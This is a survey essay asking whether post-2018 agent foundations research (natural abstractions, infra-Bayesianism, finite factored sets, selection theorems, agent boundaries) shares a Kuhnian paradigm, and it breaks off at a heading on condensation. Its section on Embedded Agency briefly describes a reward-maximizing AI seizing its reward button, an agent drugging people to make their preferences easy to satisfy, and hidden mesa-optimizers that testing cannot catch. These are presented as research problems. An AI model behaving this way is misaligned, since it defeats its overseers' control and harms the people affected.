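# Agent Foundations After 2018: One Paradigm or Several Separate Research Programs?

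## Classic agent foundations and what a shared paradigm would require

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Its researchers look for a mathematical account of agents, systems whose actions an observer can understand as steering the world toward particular outcomes. The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2018 several small research programs have carried it on, each with its own founding texts, tools and questions. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Altair (2023) compares the hoped-for theory with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which let them answer questions about what computers can and cannot do.

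These programs may be parts of one emerging science, or they may only share an origin. The answer depends on what they inherited from classic agent foundations and on what counts as a paradigm.

### The standard model of a rational agent

Economics, statistics and AI share a textbook picture of rationality. An agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a prior probability. When evidence *e* arrives, the agent revises the probability of each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' law, P(*h*|*e*) = P(*e*|*h*)P(*h*)/P(*e*), which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the evidence well. The agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. The agent takes whichever available action has the highest average utility it can expect.

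The learning half of this picture has a strong guarantee. If a hypothesis *h* starts with probability π(*h*), the agent assigns any sequence of evidence at least π(*h*) times the probability that *h* assigns it, because the agent's forecast is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. Under log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, the agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of *h* by at most log(1/π(*h*)). For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, this limit is about ten bits, however long the sequence is.

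In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the picture to its extreme with AIXI, an ideal agent whose hypotheses are all the computable environments. The MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step *k*, where *m* is the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

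The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* under consideration when a universal computer *U* runs it on the agent's actions. Each program is one possible environment, and its weight is 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The sums that alternate with the maxima average over whatever the environment may send back, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will also choose well at every later step.

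AIXI is entirely separate from the environment it acts on. It sends actions through one channel and receives observations and rewards through another. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and they find the same assumption, that the agent is separate from its environment, throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

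### What MIRI's earlier work was for

Before 2018, MIRI's research aimed at the theory that designers of a smarter-than-human system would need before they could justifiably trust it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not justify such trust, because an intelligent search can find shortcuts that no tester foresaw. Their example was a genetic algorithm that was meant to make an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They used chess to illustrate what theory can contribute. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of possible games. Nobody can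 build the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program without the idea, and they wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

MIRI announced the agenda in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), with six supporting papers. Their topics were how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out (logical uncertainty), how it could trust a successor smarter than itself (Vingean reflection), how it could be made to accept correction (corrigibility), and how it could learn what to value. The name "Agent Foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the overview to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. MIRI introduced that second agenda in *New paper* (2016) and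 said it would take about half of the research team's time.

### The "Embedded Agency" list

Demski and Garrabrant released *Embedded Agency* (2018) as a text and as a hand-drawn sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A paper version followed in early 2019, and they substantially updated all versions in August 2020. *Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about herself and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant had no theory of embedded agents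 like Emmy, and they sorted what was missing into four parts.

Decision theory is the part about choosing. Alexei can treat the world as a function from his actions to results and pick the best input, but Emmy's action is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own source code and searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem states that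 whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. Adding a little uncertainty about the action often does not help, since the same argument can still hold within whatever probability remains.

Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent smaller than the world. They face the problem of non-realizability, which means that the true world is not among the hypotheses the agent can represent. The log-loss guarantee still holds, because it only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, but much else fails. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads one time in three or two times in three, when the coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds wander at random,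 and the learner swings endlessly between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation among the possible consequences of non-realizability, along with uncalibrated probabilities and bad estimates of latent variables (unobserved quantities that a model posits to explain what is observed). AIXI has the same problem, since the known optimality results for its actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

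An agent that builds a successor or keeps learning must hand its goals to something more capable than itself. Demski and Garrabrant call this robust delegation, and one of its puzzles is wireheading. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it does. A capable enough AIXI would seize the button, because that earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed having the agent score the expected outcomes of its plans with its present utility function instead of predicting how much reward it will receive. A plan to tamper with the utility function would then score badly under the present one. This still leaves the problem of how to specify the function. If the agent learns it from human preferences, it could make those preferences very easy to satisfy by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

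Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside a single agent. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself searching for something, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from that of the search that found it. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. Such a program is hard to detect by testing. Suppose that, among programs of length *L*, safe ones print 1 forever and unsafe ones print 1 for a long time before printing 0. To be certain that a program is safe, a tester must wait as long as the slowest unsafe program of that length takes to print its first 0. That waiting time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Dividing it by the exponentially many programs of length *L*, to get an average case, still leaves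 a function that grows faster than any computable one.

Demski and Garrabrant insist that these four parts are subproblems of a single problem, and they describe the list as largely a "refactoring" of the older agenda. That seems right. All six of the 2014 topics reappear, with logical uncertainty now under world-models, and Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility under delegation. Only subsystem alignment lacks its own heading in the earlier document. The attitude changed more than the topics did. The older agenda started from the question of what would be valuable to know for aligning AI, whereas Demski and Garrabrant presented a central mystery about how the world works and likened their research to science rather than engineering. They did not issue the list as a plan of work for a field. A member of MIRI's staff later described it as the pair's own take on the Agent Foundations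 problems, and reported that Garrabrant saw it less as an agenda than as a cluster of related confusions.

### Five later programs

Five programs have since taken up the subject.

- Natural abstractions, which John Wentworth began developing around 2020, investigates whether very different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.
- Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces the single probability distribution of the standard model with a set of them, so that an agent can have guarantees under non-realizability.
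- Finite factored sets, which Garrabrant published in 2021, are a way of writing possible worlds as combinations of independent factors and inferring from these which events come before which.
- Selection theorems, a program Wentworth named in 2021, are results about what structure a system must have if it performs well or survives selection.
- Research on agent boundaries, which Andrew Critch set going in 2022, tries to define the line between an agent and its surroundings through the variables that everything crossing it must pass through.

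### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Researchers in the field often borrow the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used it in more than one way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates a wide sense from a narrow one. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community is committed to, including its theories, instruments, values and assumptions about what the world contains. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a particular solved problem that the community treats as a model of good work. One of Kuhn's examples is Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The narrow sense explains the wide one because researchers who agree that a problem has been solved impressively also come to agree on the theory, methods and vocabulary used to solve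 it.

An exemplar has to be striking enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Once they adopt it, they use it to find new puzzles, decide how to attack them, and judge the answers. Kuhn called this kind of research "normal science." Its practitioners reasonably expect that each puzzle has an answer and that familiar methods will reach it, and their results accumulate.

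A field is in its pre-paradigm period until it has its first exemplar. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, Kuhn describes the study of light before Newton. Several schools competed, each building on the phenomena its own theory explained best, and every writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from scratch. The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century was similar. Most of the experimenters read one another's work, yet their theories had no more than a family resemblance until Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, helped win the field over to his theory. Kuhn thought the schools' work was useful, since Newton and Franklin both drew on it.

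Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems need, is a good example of a field with a paradigm. It is closer to agent foundations than chemistry is, because it also studies an abstraction by proving theorems. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability, a basic problem in logic, is NP-complete, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into it. A year later Richard Karp used similar translations to show that 20 more problems are just as hard, and many others have extended the list in the same way. A newcomer who opens a paper in the field will usually find a familiar type of result, such as an algorithm, a lower bound or a completeness proof, and can judge what it adds without knowing who wrote it or which school the writer belongs to.

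### Four tests

Kuhn wrote that paradigms are the source of a community's "methods, problem-field, and standards of solution", and that normal research is cumulative. This gives four things to look for among the programs: shared problems, tools, and standards of success, and work that builds on earlier results.

Research programs share problems if a solution in one would settle an open question in another. Studying the same subject is not enough, since the early schools of optics all studied light but did not share problems.

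To count towards a shared paradigm, the programs' common tools must be more specific than probability theory and proving theorems, which much of economics and statistics also relies on. The programs must use the same definitions and constructions, or be able to translate between them. Translation can be enough, as it was for electricians after Franklin. They kept disagreeing about whether electricity was one fluid or two, but soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, treated them as equivalent, and carried on within one paradigm.

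Two programs share standards if researchers in one would recognise a success in the other as a success, and for the same reasons. Agreement on correctness is not enough, because everyone may accept that a proof is valid while disagreeing about whether the theorem reveals anything about agents. Kuhn observed that schools which differ over what counts as a problem and a solution tend to talk past each other.

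Cumulative building means that later results in one program use earlier results from another as premises or parts. Citation is weak evidence of it, since the electricians read each other's books without building on each other's results in this way.

All four tests are matters of degree, and a field can pass one while failing another. Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, calls the field pre-paradigmatic because it has no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods, but also holds that researchers generally agree on the cluster of problems they need them for. A single program can also meet all four tests on its own even if the programs taken together meet none. Kuhn allowed for this. In his example, the fluid theory of electricity guided the research of the subgroup that believed in it well before the rest of the electricians had anything in common.

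## Four answers to whether the programs share a paradigm

People who work on agent foundations, or near it, have given four accounts of how its programs are related. Some see one subject being studied from several directions. Others see individuals working in parallel. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thinks the field drifted apart for a decade, then partly converged in 2025. Still others think "paradigm" is the wrong thing to ask about. These views come mostly from forum posts and comments, several of them about AI alignment as a whole, so applying them to the five programs requires some interpretation.

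### One subject under several attacks

The case for a single subject relies on the history of computability. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians shared an informal idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out by following instructions, and tried several formal definitions of it. Some were too narrow. For example, the primitive recursive functions, which allow only loops whose length is fixed in advance, leave out Ackermann's function, although anyone can compute it by following rules. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, Kurt Gödel's general recursive functions and Alan Turing's machines looked nothing alike, but they turned out to define exactly the same functions.

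Alex Altair and a collaborator, Elizabeth, discuss this history as a model for agent foundations in a dialogue on how paradigms form. Altair thinks Turing's description of what it means to follow an algorithm was compelling in itself, and that the equivalence proofs then settled the matter. Claude Shannon's definition of information won acceptance in a similar way. Shannon derived it from axioms that seemed intuitively right, then proved theorems that were plainly useful for building communications systems. Neither Turing nor Shannon was trying to predict an observation. Altair expects that if agent foundations ever gets a paradigm, it will be because someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it thinks, "Oh yeah, they nailed it."

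Elizabeth suggested a definition that also suits this view, in which a paradigm is a single solution to problems people had believed were unrelated. Newton's physics, for example, gave both the speed of a falling apple and the orbit of the moon. Altair thought this might describe how a field gets its first paradigm, since Kuhn wrote mostly about how one paradigm replaces another. By this definition, a paradigm for the five programs would be a theory of agents that yields results about, say, both boundaries and non-realizability.

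If there is one subject, we would expect a variety of formalisms at this stage. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says that researchers in the field use mathematical methods to understand a real phenomenon and are still working out which mathematical objects fit it, so the field is not quite mathematics or science. He sees no role for experiments in his own research. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents and only need to understand it, just as axioms and definitions already settle whether a conjecture is true. If he is right, people who start from different formalisms have some reason to expect to reach the same conclusions.

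Vanessa Kosoy, who co-founded infra-Bayesianism, goes further and holds that a simple mathematical theory of agency exists, as simple theories of probability and computational complexity do. Her best guess at its outline includes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, and she thinks the theory should also explain how agents can have goals that are not about their own sensory data. She favours this guess because it is simple, meets requirements that seem natural and yields non-trivial theorems, and because she has found no better alternative. She admitted to a sceptic that this was hard for an outsider to check, and offered to explain what was wrong with any rival theory the sceptic could name. Her firm belief that agency is a single subject is therefore compatible with thinking that everyone else has the wrong theory of it.

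Altair does not claim that the field has already had a breakthrough like Turing's definition of computability. When Elizabeth asked whether it was reducing anyone's confusion yet, he answered, "Oh, no." Computability may also be a poor guide. A long critical comment on *Agent foundations* points to a selection effect, in which people remember the intuitive ideas that mathematicians managed to formalise neatly, and says computation may be a nearly unique case. Another reader replied with more successes, among them Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Leo Szilard's treatment of Maxwell's demon and information theory. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists later checked and corrected them by experiment. That answer seems to fit Galileo better than Turing, whose definition mathematicians accepted without any experiment.

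A different worry is that "agent" may name several things. *A phylogeny of agents* gives the example of an ant colony, which an economist sees as a market, a biologist as an organism and a cognitive scientist as an information processor. All three have evidence for their view, since the economist's models predict foraging patterns, the biologist's explain how the colony adapts to change, and the cognitive scientist's capture how it solves optimization problems. If each program's mathematics likewise fits its own kind of agent, no single definition will cover them all. The clearest sign of that would be mature formalisms that each count a different set of systems as agents, with no good reason to call any of the formalisms too narrow.

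### Parallel work by individuals

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has a more demanding reading of Kuhn, and he thinks people often misunderstand what it means to call alignment "preparadigmatic". He points to Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by being more successful than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners already recognise as acute. On this reading, rival camps reach a paradigm when one approach solves a problem that all of them already thought important, not by explaining their approaches to one another until they settle on some average.

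Kwa was arguing against John Wentworth, the founder of natural abstractions, who had written that researchers in a field without a paradigm must put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and agenda. Kwa thought they should talk to other camps mainly to learn which problems those camps care about, and then work on those problems with their own methods. He was writing about alignment as a whole and did not say that the programs of agent foundations are separate. But his criterion implies that they are working in parallel, however closely their members read one another, until one program solves a problem that the others already considered important.

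People on the forum have repeated a blunter remark, that most people doing MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it all wrong. One researcher who agreed compared the discussion there to crabs in a bucket, but had seen much less of this in academic-style papers on alignment. The researcher blamed the forum's incentives, which reward finding fault with someone else's paradigm more than building a new one. If that is right, the remark is weaker evidence against a shared paradigm than it looks, because some of the disagreement comes from those incentives.

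Altair and Kwa disagree about whether shared confusion can substitute for a shared problem. In a comment on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a forum post about judging research directions, a reader argues that a group can agree that something doesn't work far more easily than it can agree on what that thing is, so whoever finally makes it work wins over even those who disliked their ideas. The reader allows one exception, on which Altair's position depends. Sometimes the agreed problem is that everyone is confused, and a new idea clears up everyone's confusion at once, as arguably happened with the Church–Turing thesis. The reader considers this uncommon because people's basic concepts can differ so widely.

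The view that the programs run in parallel would start to fail if researchers in one program accepted a result from another as the answer to one of their own questions. It would be a strong counterexample, at least for those two programs, if Kosoy accepted a theorem about natural abstractions in this way, or if Wentworth accepted an infra-Bayesian guarantee.

### Divergence, then partial convergence

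For most of the past decade, Demski's experience fitted the picture of parallel work. In *Research Reflections*, Demski (2025) recalls research partnerships that began with a sense of a common project and then slowly drifted apart. He attributes this to the lack of a paradigm, which leaves researchers to rely on their own sense of progress. Two people's tastes can agree on ordinary cases but differ at the extremes, so a deep disagreement becomes more likely the further each person follows their own taste.

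Demski dates the change to a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in the spring of 2025. He gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year, and afterwards had a conversation with Scott Garrabrant that was much like earlier ones, except that this one bore directly on his own research. Over the next weeks his discussions with close colleagues Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and a researcher known as TJ changed too, and it seemed to him that "after all our diverse explorations, we had arrived at a shared space." He left out Sahil, another member of his usual circle, whose work still felt distinct.

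Arb Research (2025) used this passage as a closing epigraph to its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The excerpt leaves out the next sentence, where Demski warns that others may not share his sense of what happened. He meant the passage sincerely, but it is his impression of a few colleagues, and he says he has only glimpsed the point of convergence "murkily".

The mathematics supports this impression. That summer Demski wrote a paper for ILIAD, an alignment conference, and found himself drawing on two of Garrabrant's frameworks, finite factored sets and Cartesian frames, and on Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. He had long admired Garrabrant's frameworks from a distance, but now they seemed to him "urgently interesting". Eisenstat's paper for the same conference introduced condensation, a theory of how to sort data into latent variables so that answering a particular question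 requires only a small part of the data. Demski considers it technically an extension of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, and a leap forward for that program.

The two papers turned out to have similar building blocks. A random variable is usually defined as a function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. For a die roll, the variable "even or odd" gives one value to 2, 4 and 6 and another to 1, 3 and 5. Eisenstat used variables of this kind and defined maps between them, so that together they form a category in the mathematical sense. Demski followed Garrabrant and represented each variable by the way it groups the outcomes, here {2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5}. Demski now thinks Eisenstat made the better choice and wants to rebuild his own ideas in that formalism. One framework could then represent both agents and the reasons for choosing one set of concepts over another. He hopes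 this would eventually show when it makes sense to model something as an agent.

This convergence does not require agreement about philosophy. Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of Eisenstat's theory, reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming that. Yet the current mathematics of condensation gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, up to relabelling. So far the dispute has made no difference to the theorems, much as the dispute over whether electricity was one fluid or two made no difference to the experiments. According to Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026), both theories try to show that agents who agree on a few variables, such as instrument readings, will under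 further assumptions share more abstract concepts too.

Other people see the same cluster. *Elementary condensation* (2026) describes a strong family resemblance between condensation and natural abstractions. Demski reports that Steve Petersen, who has his own formal theory of abstraction, was excited at ILIAD about bringing it together with condensation, natural latents and Daniel Dennett's "real patterns". Arb's reviewers list natural latents, condensation and factored space models (a later version of finite factored sets) under one heading, *Natural abstractions*, and give Kosoy's agenda a separate entry. Their classification is rough, because they spent only about two hours on each entry and grouped work partly by who collaborates with whom.

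The cluster in Demski's account leaves out a good deal, including selection theorems. Its closest link to infra-Bayesianism is a resemblance he noticed between a distinction in his paper and one that Alexander Appel, Kosoy's co-founder, had made in work on decision theory. Some of the overlap between programs is just shared personnel, since Eisenstat co-wrote the paper on factored space models. Demski also did not develop Garrabrant's ideas as Garrabrant had intended, and Garrabrant has since explained significant differences to him.

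Demski thinks developing the idea properly may take years. If his reformulation never appears, or nobody outside his circle finds a use for it, then what he noticed in 2025 was probably just a period of good conversations. A theorem that needed definitions from two of the programs would be much better evidence of a shared paradigm than any number of reports that the programs feel close.

### Doubts about the measure

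Some who doubt that "paradigm" is a useful measure doubt Kuhn himself. One forum commenter objects that his ideas are not universally accepted and have no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his book. The commenter would be persuaded by a study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure and tested them on data since the 1960s. The commenter also expects theories of agents to resemble biology more than physics, with much of the work remaining after researchers agree on the broad picture. Finally, the commenter argues that Kuhn mostly described fields driven by discovery, where people can disagree completely about what progress is. The commenter thinks people in AI safety largely agree on the goal, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, but are confused about how to reach it.

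That last argument seems weaker for agent foundations than for AI safety in general, because researchers disagree about what would count as understanding embedded agency.

In the dialogue with Elizabeth, Altair raises a separate worry about the fit. He says scientists can check whether a solution predicts reality, but in a mathematical field it feels more subjective whether anyone has solved the problem. This difference is real, but complexity theorists don't test their theorems against observations either, and they still agree on problems, methods and standards.

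Others accept Kuhn's account of paradigms but propose a different goal for the field. A member of the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, used to think that alignment should try to become paradigmatic, but now thinks it should become a field that can create a paradigm, go through a crisis and create a new one. This person argues that research before and after a paradigm depends equally on the community's ability to agree on what counts as progress, so that ability matters more than the phase the field is in. A colleague doubted that anyone could steer a field towards good paradigms, and feared that formal ratings of research would reward popularity over contact with reality. A reader suggested checking this by taking older results that researchers now count as progress and seeing how highly people rated them at the time.

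Wentworth seems to see his program as one step in such a sequence. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which he said that natural abstraction was not a good paradigm but would probably lead to one closer to what alignment needs. He guessed that the right one was "maybe 3" paradigms away. The account is from memory, but if it is accurate, he has no particular reason to want today's formalisms to merge.

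These two sets of doubts are in tension, since the proposal for cycles relies on the pattern of paradigm, crisis and replacement that the sceptic of Kuhn considers poorly supported. Neither affects the narrower questions of whether the programs share problems, tools and standards and whether they build on one another's results. Those questions make sense even if Kuhn was wrong about how sciences develop. The word "paradigm" is useful if these features tend to occur together, so that programs with common tools also come to share standards and use each other's theorems. If they don't, it is better to describe each feature separately.

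### Where the answers part

Several of these answers are compatible. For example, agency could be a single subject even if its researchers work in parallel, as people studying light did before Newton. Applying the four tests to the answers makes the real disagreements clearer.

Kwa's reading requires several programs to recognise a common problem before anyone solves it. Altair's does not, because the connection between two problems may become visible only after someone has solved both, as with the apple and the moon. A lack of common problems today would therefore be strong evidence that the programs are working in parallel but only weak evidence against their sharing a single subject.

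The answers differ most in what they predict about the formal tools. If agency is like computability, all the successful formalisms, including infra-Bayesianism, should eventually prove translatable into one another. Demski's experience supports a more modest forecast, that natural abstractions, condensation, factored sets and perhaps boundaries will converge. If the work is merely parallel, the formalisms should continue to resemble one another without any theorems connecting them.

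Altair's hope also depends on shared standards, since he expects people to know the right framework when they read it. Demski's explanation of the earlier drift is a reason to doubt this, because researchers who have each followed their own taste for ten years may not recognise the same thing as an answer. Kwa avoids this problem by relying on problems the camps agreed on beforehand. Under the proposal for cycles of paradigms, the ability to agree is the main thing a field has to get right.

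Only Demski points to a case of cumulative work that has already happened, Eisenstat's extension of Wentworth's mathematics. Many such cases would refute the view that the programs are working in parallel. The view that they share a single subject is the hardest of the four to test now, because it could be true even if such cases took a long time to appear.

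## Natural abstractions and condensation

Natural abstractions and condensation are both attempts to explain when different minds will share concepts. Work on natural abstractions, the older of the two, starts from John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds, human and artificial, will settle on many of the same concepts. The hypothesis is relevant to agents because people care about trees, cars and other people, not the underlying quantum states, so a theory of what an agent wants needs some account of what such things are. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discussed the hypothesis as part of a plan for understanding agency.

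### From information at a distance to redundancy

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary of the system contains everything about it that is relevant to distant parts of the world. Human-compatibility means these summaries are the concepts people already use. Convergence means a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

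A gear, for example, contains a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth attributes this to noise and chaos, which destroy most detail before it can reach distant parts of a system. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos wipes out everything else an observer knew about their positions and speeds.

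Later in 2021 he expressed this idea as the "telephone theorem", named after the children's game. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it, the amount of information about the first variable can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, each variable passes on the remaining information almost perfectly. Therefore, only information that the chain conserves can matter at a great distance.

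Applying the theorem requires choosing a series of nested layers around the system to define what counts as far away, and different layers can give different summaries. Wentworth's next definition used redundancy. It involves repeatedly picking a variable at random from a collection, erasing it, and redrawing it from its distribution given the others. This eventually destroys information that only one variable held, but information that many variables share can survive. He also tried defining an abstraction as the smallest latent variable whose value, once known, makes all the parts of a system independent. The current theory combines redundancy with this independence condition.

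### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents can translate each other's concepts. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous by pointing out that theories with the same testable predictions can have entirely different internal structures. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

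Divide the observations into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent given its value:

$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

If a die's bias is unknown, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because it suggests the die is loaded. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones, so the bias is a mediator.

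A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if each part Xⱼ alone determines it, meaning that H(Λ′|Xⱼ) = 0 for every *j*. Here H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after learning B. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, insofar as any one patch reveals the colour. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty only has to be below some small error.

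A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is a mediator because the detailed states of the chunks are independent given the temperature, and it is redundant because any one chunk is enough to determine it.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent over the same parts. The intuition is that whatever two parts have in common must pass through the mediator. If each part alone reveals Λ′, then Λ′ is something they have in common, so the mediator must contain it. With two parts and exact conditions, this takes one line to prove:

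$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) = 0$$

The first equality holds because Λ′ is a function of X₁, and X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once Λ is known. The inequality holds because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell show that when the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median (whichever side came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, but the median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch leaves some uncertainty about it when the coin is nearly fair. Summing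 over every possible pair of head counts gives an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, for an average of 0.06 bits. Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median given the bias to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The one-line argument gives a tighter limit of 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

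The median is not a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't explain that similarity. The bias rounded to a few decimal places would explain more of the connection between the batches, but finer rounding also makes it harder to determine the value from either batch alone.

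Alice's guarantee follows from the theorem. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's determines hers. The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. By the same reasoning, he can use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. Alice can therefore guarantee translation exactly when her latent is natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

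This guarantee requires the agents to agree on some observables, on how to divide them into at least two parts, and on the probabilities of what they will observe. It also requires both agents' latents to account for all the dependence between the parts. The agents may disagree about any other observables.

An exact natural latent exists only if the parts satisfy some constraint without exception, such as having equal temperatures, and are otherwise independent. If two bits match 90% of the time, for example, no non-trivial function of one always equals a function of the other, so they have no exact natural latent. Approximate natural latents are more common, but the error can depend on how the observer groups the data. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, while either half of a thousand rolls gives a good estimate.

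The theorem also does not show that a learner will find a natural latent where one exists, though Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it should suit a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest possible redundant latent, which should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input.

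An earlier version of the theory had a weaker redundancy condition. Each part alone had to be as informative about the latent as all the parts together, but it did not have to determine the latent's value. In *Natural latents*, the forum version of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell call their previous paper "mediocre" because these "stochastic" latents gave weaker guarantees of translation. They had kept stochastic latents because they were more general. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stronger, "deterministic" one exists with a comparable error, and they offered a bounty for a proof.

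After four months, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours on it as part of a Dovetail project and found a fatal flaw. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step, but a year later they announced a new proof in a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It is a good sign that outsiders could learn this mathematics well enough to correct its inventors, because the program has been mainly the work of one or two people.

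### Condensation

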